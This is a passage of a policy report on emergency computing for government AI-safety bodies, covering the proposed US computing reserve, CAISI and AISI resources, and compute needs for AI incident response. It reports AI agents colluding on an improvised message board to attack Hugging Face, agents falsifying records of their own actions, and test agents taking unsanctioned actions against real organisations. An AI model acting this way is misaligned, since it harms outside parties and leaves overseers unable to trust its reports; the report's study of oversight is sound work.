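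The notes from the charts give examples:

- NASA would need emergency authority to give computing time to people who were not already in its systems.
- The National Institutes of Health would need emergency authority to let new users see restricted data.
- The Defense Department's large computers were open only to its own users with security clearances.
- Some computing centres would have to amend their governing documents to make emergency response part of their mission.

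Federal agencies already have some relevant legal authority. Under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law, FEMA can assign tasks to other agencies once the President has declared a disaster or emergency. The Economy Act lets one agency pay another for services. Participants also listed the Defense Production Act, which gives the President some powers over private industry. None of these laws was written with computing time in mind, and the exercise did not test whether they would be enough.

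Experience in 2020 suggests that the warning about months of delay does not apply to every case. The Department of Energy, the NSF and NASA joined the Consortium within days and without new legislation. But each mostly gave time for open research on machines it owned or funded, which was close to what it already did. The obstacle is likely to be greater when an agency has to share restricted data, admit users with no connection to its mission, or do operational work for another department. A reserve that accepted sensitive work, as the blueprint recommended, would face these problems much more often than the Consortium did.

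The participants disagreed about whether agencies should sign agreements with one another or each sign one with the Reserve. Ten agencies would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, but only ten if each signed with the Reserve. Signing with the Reserve would work only if it had the legal standing to sign.

Some agencies must make their data public while others must keep it confidential, and participants from both kinds expected trouble working together. One agency reported that disputes over who would bear the legal risk for intellectual property had already limited its partnerships with companies.

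Cohen and Patel recommend holding regular exercises with more detailed scenarios and bringing in companies, universities and emergency services. They also want agencies to secure the necessary authorities before a crisis.

### The DECIDE workshop

In March 2025, NITRD, the Department of Energy and the NSF invited researchers and officials to a two-day workshop in Virginia on using computers to support urgent decisions. Several of the Consortium's founders and managers attended, including Parashar (by then at the University of Utah), Michael Rosenfield of IBM, John Towns and Dan Stanzione. Google and Microsoft also sent people, so some of the companies missing from the exercise were represented this time.

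The workshop dealt mainly with research problems: how to measure uncertainty quickly, combine different models, and present results so that an official can act on them. The phone-location models of 2020 had shown the need for this work. But SCI Institute's *DECIDE*, the event's web page, excluded data-sharing agreements from the workshop's scope. Seven months earlier, participants in the exercise had named agreements and legal authority as the harder problem.

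The report of the DECIDE workshop (2025), dated June, finds "a clear need to create and establish" the Reserve. Its authors recommend:

- two exercises a year, each followed by several months of analysis;
- standing teams of decision scientists and computing staff, paid through awards lasting several years;
- specialist teams to write realistic scenarios;
- a consortium or centre to coordinate the work, starting with an agreed form of governance.

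They also call for investment in core computing resources for the Reserve, with spare capacity for large events. This goes further than borrowing time on existing machines and would bring back the largest cost in the blueprint.

The request for standing teams is probably the most practical part. Epidemic models took up much of the Texas centre's staff time in 2020, and a team that had already run such models in an exercise could start much sooner. The proposed exercises would check whether the right model is available in the right place, and whether an answer would take ten minutes or three months.

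Little had been settled by the time of the workshop. The blueprint had outlined an office, an oversight body and an advisory board in 2021, but nearly four years later the workshop report recommended defining a governance structure as an initial step.

### The Reserve's status in 2026

The pilot office has at least one identifiable member of staff, Ann Schwartz, whom the DECIDE workshop's report lists as the Reserve's programme manager. In February 2026, NITRD's page for the office described the pilot as an initiative "to envision a pathway" to rapid computing access in a national crisis. It listed the Army, the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the National Institutes of Health, the NSF and NITRD's own coordinating office as members, but not NASA, FEMA or CISA.

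| Proposed in 2021 | On the public record by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programme office, $2 million a year | A pilot office with a named manager; no budget listed |
| Shared platform, $2 million a year | None listed |
| 20% extra computing capacity | No separate line in the main federal computing research budget tables |
| Agreements with suppliers and agencies | "Pre-approved access protocols" listed as a goal; no signed agreement listed |
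| At least one exercise a year | One discussion exercise, in August 2024 |
| Activation in a crisis | None listed |

*Sources: National Science and Technology Council, Cohen and Patel, NITRD, National Science and Technology Council.*

Some work may have happened despite these gaps. NITRD's page is short, an office may hold draft agreements it has not published, and a sum as small as $2 million could sit inside a larger budget line. But for a reserve to work, researchers and emergency managers must know that it exists and how to ask for help, and the page describes no application process.

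NITRD also compares the Reserve to the Strategic National Stockpile, which stores medicines and medical supplies for emergencies. The air fleet was a better model because unused computing time cannot be saved for later, as masks can. The government can still prepare machines, software and agreements in advance.

No official account explains why progress has been so slow. A lack of sympathetic officials may have mattered at first, but it is a less convincing explanation now that Kratsios chairs the National Science and Technology Council and Gil is also in government. Money and scope seem more likely causes. The council can coordinate agencies but has no budget for supercomputers, and each agency would have to defend the extra 20% to Congress as insurance against an emergency that nobody has yet defined. The urgency of March 2020 has also passed.

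The planners' main examples do not include an AI emergency. The council's 2021 list consisted of natural disasters, epidemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble. The 2024 exercise used the gas spill and the eruption. A preparatory paper for the DECIDE workshop named extreme weather and other disasters, supply chains, pandemics and the power grid. In all of these examples, AI is a tool for analysing data or supporting decisions.

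Among the planned uses, responding to cyberattacks comes closest to responding to an AI crisis. The council named cybersecurity as a use for the Reserve, and the DECIDE workshop report lists cyberattacks among the threats to prepare for. If an AI system were carrying out an attack, responders might be able to request computing on those grounds. But the report focuses mainly on modeling how power and water systems could withstand an attack and recover. Testing the AI system itself would need different software, security and specialists. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, is not among the pilot office's listed members.

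## What computing power government AI bodies have, and what a crisis would ask of them

CAISI and AISI have no working computing reserve to call on, so in an AI crisis they would rely on their own budgets, the machines they already use and whatever access the AI companies give them. Two investigations in the summer of 2026 give some idea of the work involved, though both were much smaller than a national emergency.

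### CAISI and AISI in late 2026

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress capped CAISI's funding at that amount, out of at least $55 million for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Federal Budget IQ reported. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher current figure of $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million in 2027. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

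A bill in Congress would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told Obernolte at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more money. He talked mainly about how hard it is to recruit experts whom companies pay far better.

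CAISI was also in some disorder. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute CAISI's findings. But a direct line to the White House allowed the Consortium's founders to bring in three federal agencies in five days.

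AISI is much better resourced. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing in two national programmes. One of the programmes is the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

Like the Consortium's nameplate capacity, the £1.5 billion is a poor measure of the computing available in an emergency, because it is the value of whole programmes that serve many other researchers. AISI does not say how many processor-hours it receives or how quickly its priority would take effect. AI Tech Connect, a small technology site, reports that AISI moved much of its research onto Isambard-AI in the nine months after the machine opened in mid-2025. If that is right, AISI's staff already have accounts and working software there, which would save time in an emergency.

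| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million (NIST: $11.0 million) | £66 million |
| Requested for 2027 | $28.0 million | Not stated |
| Technical staff | Not stated | More than 100 |
| Own machines and cloud accounts | Not stated | A research environment of virtual machines, size not stated |
| Public supercomputers | Not stated | Priority access, share not stated |
| Developers' models | Role in the government's testing before release | Access before release, in some cases with safety filters off |

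*Sources: FedScoop, Gates and Szakal, AISI, CNA.*

CAISI has a link to the Department of Energy's laboratories, which run large computers, through a task force on national security testing that it set up in November 2024. The task force included the department and ten of its laboratories, but this does not by itself give CAISI time on their machines. Unless CAISI has a separate arrangement, it would have to request time in a crisis, much as the Consortium's researchers did.

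Access to the developers' models is at least as important as machine time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not share the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), so outside testers send requests to the company's own machines. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Such access costs a government little, but the extra computing power a tester can get in a crisis then depends largely on how much capacity the company is willing to free up.

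### METR's review at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside review, which began that evening. Two people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, four weeks after they started and more than six weeks after the attack ended.

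They had two main sets of records. One was a copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) At 250 words a minute, a person would need 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about a century of full-time work.

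The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. OpenAI provided this usage, worth about $400,000, for free and raised the limit on how much text they could process.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant activity covered | Token limit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Not yet estimated | 40 million |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | About 30% | 180 million |
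| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% | 400 million |

*Source: METR.*

Both the data and the computing grew, so their effects are hard to separate. METR found the higher limits very helpful, but says the team could work out who had written and read each message because it had nearly all the transcripts. On the third visit, the team learned that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The team might have missed this with the smaller set, however much computing power it had.

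METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented the investigators from trying to reproduce what had happened. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing available. The investigators instead estimated them from clues in the text. Where they could check, their estimates were usually accurate to within a minute.

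Another problem was that their AI reader, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the models under investigation, since it ran the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. It often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and it once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A government body would want at least two unrelated models for this job.

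The reviewers also ran out of time to read the AI's analysis, which came to well over a thousand pages. They took in little of the output from several of their twelve searches. More computing power would have added to this backlog unless there were also more people to do the reading.

### AISI's 122 test runs

The second case began inside a government AI body. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where it tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. It ran seven models 122 times in total, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' safety filters. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what followed.

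AISI stopped every run and isolated the affected machines within an hour of the alert. Over the next hours and days, its staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. In ten runs they found 19 actions against real people or organisations, the earliest on 25 July. None appears to have caused real harm, although AISI admits that some came close to doing so.

Unlike METR's staff, AISI's staff had the complete records from the start, and they had about a tenth as many runs to review. But they had no monitor built to watch the tests as they happened, and general security monitoring caught the problem up to three days late. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and on 1 October it published an update on the changes and the remaining work. Live monitoring of agents usually means having a second AI model read what the first one does, so every future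 test will need more computing power.

AISI also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models during the first hour. That was prudent, but it poses a problem for any crisis plan that relies on those models to read the logs.

A few dozen runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model takes unsanctioned actions. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). For one case in 35, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from under 0.1% to about 15%. These figures apply only to this test, in which some agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or to what extent the agents believed the test was fictional. Answering either question would take more runs under varied conditions.

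### The price of one round of tests

Few testers publish what they spend. The clearest recent figure comes from a mathematics test described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At Epoch AI's request, Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected 68 significant and difficult ones that were still unsolved. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Testing one model therefore costs at most $20,400, and takes at most three days if all the attempts run at once.

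The round for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000, close to the maximum, because nearly every attempt used up its budget without producing a proof. Astra was the only one of the five models to solve any problems, and it solved two.

At that price, even CAISI could pay for about 490 rounds of testing with its $10 million if it spent nothing on staff. So the need to run a single round of tests on a model that a company already sells doesn't justify building an emergency computing scheme.

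But the cap also affected the result. When Epoch AI tried the same problems again with Astra, allowing more money and several attempts, the total number solved rose from two to five. Those five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing across all attempts. The cheapest successful attempts at the three additional problems each cost more than $300, at $363, $405 and $617, so a tester who kept to the cap would have concluded that Astra could not solve them. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (Epoch AI, 2026).

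Failing to detect a dangerous skill in a model might do harm, unlike failing to find a proof. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has also released optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and continues testing where it is uncertain. That should save money on clear cases, leaving more for uncertain ones.

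The $300 limit also reflects the price a customer pays on an ordinary day. It doesn't show whether the company could supply fifty times as much the next day, when it might be restricting the model or using its machines for its own investigation. It also excludes the cost of isolated networks, security staff and people to interpret the results, which are needed for a cyber test but largely unnecessary for a mathematics test.

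### Five computing tasks in a crisis

A crisis would probably involve several kinds of computing at once. Most of it would be inference, which means running an existing model. Only one of the five tasks below is mainly training, which means creating or changing a model.

| Task | Inference or training | Are the suspect model's weights needed? | How soon | Rough quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a suspect model again at scale | Inference | No, if the developer gives full access | Hours to days | 300 to 3,000 runs, up to 150 billion tokens |
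| Reproducing a failure | Inference, plus computers for the simulated setting | Yes, if the developer has withdrawn the model or cannot help | Days | From dozens of runs to thousands of agents at once |
| Reading agent logs | Inference | No | Hours for a first look, weeks for a full account | Tens of billions of tokens |
| Scanning software for flaws | Inference | No | Days to weeks | About 250 billion tokens for 1,000 programs |
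| Training a detector | Training | Only to change the model itself | Days | Tens of processor-hours for a small one |

*The quantities are rough estimates, explained below.*

The number of runs needed to retest a model for a failure depends on how rare the failure is. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, a tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. On its harder cyber tasks, AISI averages five runs of up to 50 million tokens each, which is reasonable for measuring a model's usual ability but too few for finding rare failures.

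Three thousand runs of that length would use up to 150 billion tokens. A tester could process that many in a little over six hours at the limit OpenAI gave METR in mid-August, or in two and a half days at the original limit. Real tests would take longer, because each step an agent takes has to wait for the one before. At $300 each, the runs would cost $900,000, or 9% of CAISI's yearly budget.

Reproducing a failure can be easy or nearly impossible. AISI owns its cyber ranges, so it can correct the faulty instructions, close off the internet and run the same models again. The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to reproduce, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a shared system, and the behaviour that mattered came from hundreds of them working together. A test with ten agents might never produce it. One attempt with 10,000 agents at $300 each would cost $3 million,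 nearly a third of CAISI's budget.

It would also require the same model. If the developer has shut the model down, will not cooperate or is itself under suspicion, the government needs the weights and a secure machine to run them on. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory, so a single copy needs at least ten processors with 100 gigabytes each. A large test would need many copies. A public AI supercomputer would help most in this situation. It would help immediately if anyone could download the suspect model's weights, since no company would have to agree.

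**Reading agent logs.** METR's review is the best guide to how many tokens would need to be read. If its 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, which is a guess, one pass through them all came to 6.5 billion tokens and the twelve searches came to 78 billion. That would take about three hours at the highest limit METR had and 33 hours at the lowest, which is most of a two-day visit.

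Any capable model can read the logs, so a government could keep accounts with several companies. It would still have to ask them to relax their safety filters. OpenAI's cyber filters blocked some of METR's analysis at first, because attack logs closely resemble a real attack. For secret logs, a government body might prefer a model it can run on its own machines, even if that model is less capable.

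**Scanning software for flaws.** If an AI system proved very good at breaking into computers, defenders would want to find the weak points before attackers did. AI models are now good enough to make it realistic to use them for this. No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025, and a year or so later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Defenders could use any model of similar skill with its filters off, not necessarily the suspect one.

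The amount of computing needed depends on how much software needs checking. Checking 1,000 widely used programs five times each, at up to 50 million tokens a run, would take up to 250 billion tokens, or about ten hours at METR's highest limit. Programmers would then need far longer to confirm and repair the flaws. In the United States, this job would fall more naturally to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, than to CAISI, although both might ask the same companies for capacity in the same week.

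**Training a safeguard or detector.** A detector is a smaller model that reads requests or answers and flags the dangerous ones. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Adapting a model of eight billion parameters on a billion tokens of examples therefore takes about 4.8 × 10^19 operations. A modern AI processor that sustains 0.4 petaflops would finish in about 33 hours, and eight of them in about four. (AI processors reach such speeds with less precise arithmetic than the world ranking of supercomputers uses, so the two kinds of petaflop are not comparable.)

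A university could supply that much computing. The hard part is collecting good examples within days and keeping the detector from blocking too many harmless requests. The developer would then have to install the detector. Retraining the suspect model requires its weights and much more computing, so in practice the developer would do it, perhaps with a government body testing the result.

### Official plans for AI incidents

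The US government has started to plan for AI incidents, but not yet for the computing needed to respond to them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry to prepare incident response teams for AI system failures. It mentions standards, response frameworks and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that teams take to an incident.

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening presentation at a May 2026 NIST workshop on the subject, divides incidents into two types. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing a model or corrupting its training data. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by failing while it runs critical infrastructure. For attacks, NIST and CAISI plan guidance that updates existing cybersecurity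 practice. For misuse and malfunction, they plan new recommendations focused on national security and public safety.

The Hugging Face attack two months later belonged to both types, because another company's agents caused the break-in by behaving in ways that company had not intended. Separate guidance could still work for such a case if the two teams share evidence, but someone would have to decide which team asks for computing first.

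Raunak and Cihon do not discuss computing, understandably, since their presentation was still defining the problem. A fly-away kit would help copy logs from a company's machines, but it could not hold enough hardware to read 1,300 long transcripts or run a large model thousands of times. For those jobs, a response team would do better with accounts that already work, an agreement from developers to lift their filters, and the phone number of someone who can raise a rate limit at night.

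## Which conditions of 2020 would hold in an AI crisis

The case for copying the Consortium rests on an analogy. In March 2020 the owners of large computers pooled them within days, so a similar pool could give CAISI or AISI surge compute in an AI crisis. The conclusion follows only if such a crisis resembles the pandemic in the ways that made the pool possible and useful. The argument needs six premises:

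1. Owners will lend their machines.
2. The machines suit the work.
3. Computing is what responders lack.
4. Researchers can publish their results.
5. The crisis lasts long enough for extra computing to matter.
6. The machines keep working.

Five of these conditions largely held in 2020. The third held only partly, because patient data and links to hospitals were often scarcer than processors.

### Owners will lend

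Nobody suspected the consortium's donors of causing the pandemic, and findings about the virus's spike protein could not damage the reputation of a donor such as IBM or give Google an advantage over Amazon. In an AI crisis, the companies with the most suitable computers would include the leading AI developers, one of which may be under investigation while others are its competitors. The cloud companies are not clearly neutral either, since Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI.

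The best evidence that a suspect might cooperate anyway comes from autumn 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Such embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch a model during training and talk to staff. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House at the end of September. By mid-October Anthropic had started giving a METR team this access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

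OpenAI's version was narrower than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI will supply models, training records and the computing for Apollo's tests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for this merely because a finding is unfavourable.

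A researcher who runs another safety group told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can see the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

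The much narrower agreement therefore came two months after the broad public promise. Legal risk may narrow such agreements further. California sued OpenAI in the same week, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company defending itself against such claims has good reason to limit what outsiders can see and write down, so it may be least willing to cooperate when investigators urgently need its help.

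Borrowing computing from a company under investigation also leaves the investigators dependent on it, even when it is generous. OpenAI set the token limit for METR's investigators in the summer, and could have lowered it as easily as it raised it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings. Free computing could meet the condition on payment, since a company can supply it whatever the evaluators find. But evaluators who hope to be invited back still have a reason to avoid displeasing the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside testers as facing "a lopsided power dynamic".

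Funding raises a similar problem. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to sell AI services to companies, which appears to conflict with the letter's condition on other business. Anthropic acknowledges that this work has no settled funding system.

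The pledges also cover evaluators whom the companies accept, rather than government bodies. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that the government put auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors answer to a public authority, and the companies they oversee can't dismiss them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed that Congress write embedded evaluators into law, which would bring the arrangement closer to bank supervision.

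A rival developer might lend machines more readily than the developer under suspicion would. But the developer under suspicion would probably object to sending its logs to a competitor, since the logs can reveal how it trains its models. In 2020, competitors could cooperate with just a promise not to influence one another, because the research contained none of their secrets.

Any company that lent computing would also give up more than in 2020. Demand for AI computing exceeds supply, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), so the company would have to turn away paying customers or delay its own work. It could easily spare the $400,000 of usage that OpenAI gave METR, but it might be much less willing to give up a tenth of a data centre for a month.

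Public owners have no such stake, and the national laboratories and universities could lend for much the same reasons as in 2020. The premise therefore holds for them, and for a developer that accepts the investigation and keeps the loan small, but their machines may not be the right ones.

### The machines suit the work

The Consortium's members had about 49,800 graphics processors (GPUs), according to its home page. Most AI work now runs on GPUs. More than 27,000 of the members' GPUs were in Summit, according to NVIDIA, which supplied them. Summit used the V100, one of the fastest GPUs available when the Consortium began, so treating all the members' GPUs as V100s gives a rough upper bound on what they could have done for AI.

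Chip speeds can only be compared at the same numerical precision. Scientific simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, which keeps about 16 significant digits. AI models work well with 16 bits (about three digits) and often with fewer. The table uses NVIDIA's published peak speeds to compare the Consortium with an illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips from 2025. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had 100,000 GPUs of an older type in 2024, and the largest sites are now bigger.

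| | GPUs | Petaflops each, 16-bit | Total petaflops, 16-bit | Petaflops each, 64-bit | Total petaflops, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium, all counted as V100s | 50,000 | 0.125 | 6,250 | 0.0078 | 390 |
| AI cluster with B200 chips | 100,000 | 2.25 | 225,000 | 0.037 | 3,700 |
| AI cluster with B300 chips | 100,000 | 2.25 | 225,000 | 0.0013 | 130 |

*Totals are the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each. The 16-bit speeds exclude a shortcut that skips zeros.*

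At the precision AI uses, one such cluster has 36 times the peak speed of all the Consortium's GPUs, and about 2,800 B200 chips would match the whole pool. Members lent only part of their machines' time. If the average share was 5%, as in the invented example for the pool's 600 petaflops, about 140 chips would match what researchers received.

Scientific and AI computers have diverged because they need different levels of numerical precision, as the 64-bit columns show. A molecular simulation repeats its calculation over millions of tiny steps, and rounding errors build up if the numbers are too imprecise. A language model can use less precise numbers, so chip makers now devote most of each chip to low-precision arithmetic. The B300, a later version of the B200, keeps almost no 64-bit capability. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would be slower than the Consortium's GPUs at the Consortium's work,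 despite being 36 times as fast at AI.

Scientific computing and AI services also differ in software and operation. Lockwood, an engineer who has worked at a national laboratory's computing centre and at Microsoft, names 64-bit arithmetic and programs in Fortran, a language from the 1950s, as the special needs of scientific computing. He also writes in his informal notes that a 50-megawatt site "sounds big to the government" but not to industry. Scientific machines usually run jobs from a queue, and each job frees its nodes when it finishes, whereas an AI service has to keep a model loaded and answer requests as they arrive.

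Memory is a further obstacle. Each of Summit's V100s had 16 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need at least 63 of them, spread over 11 nodes that exchange data for every token. Six B200s could hold the same model. The volunteers' computers that ran Folding@home would be even less useful, although by NVIDIA's count they contained 356,000 of its GPUs. A home computer can't hold a model that large, home internet connections are too slow to split it across many computers, and no government would send a dangerous model to strangers.

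A future pool could, however, use more powerful machines than the Consortium had in 2020. Oak Ridge retired Summit in 2024. Isambard-AI, the British machine to which AISI has priority access, has 5,448 NVIDIA chips with a combined peak of roughly 5,400 petaflops at 16 bits. That is about 86% of the upper bound for all the Consortium's GPUs. Public machines of this kind suit the work well, and the main limit is how few of them there are.

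Reading 400 million tokens a minute, METR's highest limit at OpenAI, would require machines rated at roughly 3,300 petaflops. That is more than half of Isambard-AI's capacity, or about 1.5% of the illustrative cluster's. The estimate assumes that a model uses 100 billion active parameters per token, which is a guess, and does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. The reading itself would then take about 1,300 petaflops, and real programs might reach 40% of a machine's peak speed.

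### Computing is what is scarce

A pool of free computers helps little if responders are short of something else, and the tests in the summer of 2026 suggest that this would be the case in many AI crises. METR's investigators gained more from receiving the missing transcripts than from a higher token limit, and they ran out of time to read what their AI reader produced.

The main study of the staffing problem is by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in 2025. They sort the specialists a government might need into eight groups, from people who test models to people who trace corrupted data, and find that most work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI, one of three organisations behind the study, lists several obstacles to bringing them in quickly:

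- Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months.
- A clearance to see Secret material typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take from six months to more than a year.
- Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and cannot get the necessary clearances.
- Experts from AI companies often hold shares or options, which conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell.
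- One of the more promising routes, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, excludes companies.

If the government had started hiring an expert on 11 March 2020, the day of the first talks about the Consortium, that person would have arrived between mid-June and mid-September. By early May, researchers had already submitted about half of all the proposals the Consortium would ever receive. Employers may also refuse to lend their experts, because a crisis makes those experts more valuable to them.

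Hiring ordinarily takes three to six months, but it might be faster in a crisis. The Consortium's organisers had also expected onboarding to be slow, until staff at the hosts gave it priority and did it in a day or two. Hiring is unlikely to speed up as much, because background checks involve more people and more legal requirements than setting up a computer account.

Much of the work does not require a government job. The Consortium's scientists stayed at their universities. The three people who examined the Hugging Face attack worked for non-profits and needed OpenAI's permission to see its records, but not a federal appointment. Obstacles to government hiring matter most when the work is classified or requires official powers.

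Computing can also replace some labour. For example, a model did most of the reading for those three investigators. A body with few experts might therefore gain more from extra computing than one with many, if it has someone competent to check the results.

Investigating a closed model first requires access to it. A national laboratory can't run a model whose developer keeps the weights, however many processors it has free. Investigators who can send requests to the model still may not learn what the developer's employees know. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that new arrangements for embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack necessary access, get too few resources or have little influence on decisions. A shortage of computing is only one of these problems.

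The science of testing is another constraint. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings other than the one tested. Making 100 times as many runs cuts the random error in an estimate by a factor of ten, but it does not correct for an unrealistic test. Wasil and colleagues imagine a scenario in which a model can tell when it is being tested, and its developers fear that this will spoil future results.

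Computing is clearly the bottleneck in a narrower set of cases, such as searching for a rare failure, recreating how thousands of agents behave together, and running many copies of a model whose weights the investigators already have. In these cases the experts know what they want to run and are allowed to run it, much like the laboratory at Columbia that had its antibodies and microscope but too few GPUs.

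### Results can be open

The Consortium could operate with few legal rules because its work was open. Its projects were open science, as Dabbar described them, so staff from competing firms could read every proposal. The structure of a viral protein can help almost anyone who studies it and harms very few people.

AI investigators would often handle material that is dangerous or secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Criminals can use a working method for breaking into a widely used program until the program's makers fix it. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may produce part of the instructions for making one. Intelligence agencies may know who stole a model only through sources they cannot reveal. Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors or because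 it is commercially sensitive, as details of computing and training are.

The Consortium's procedure would fail at its first step with material like this, because a matching committee with members from several cloud firms should not read a proposal that describes an unfixed flaw in one of those firms' products. For classified work, the host's administrators would also need security clearances, and government vetting would delay the loan of machines.

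A government could say publicly that a model is dangerous and withhold the evidence. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to do something similar. Apollo may explain how OpenAI's deletions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This is better than publishing nothing, but outside scientists still could not repeat the work and would have to trust the evaluator.

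Some tasks need little secrecy. Researchers could openly test whether a published model follows dangerous instructions, as long as they describe the model's answers without printing them. It is harder to judge whether detectors need secrecy, because publishing one lets more people use it but also lets attackers practise evading it.

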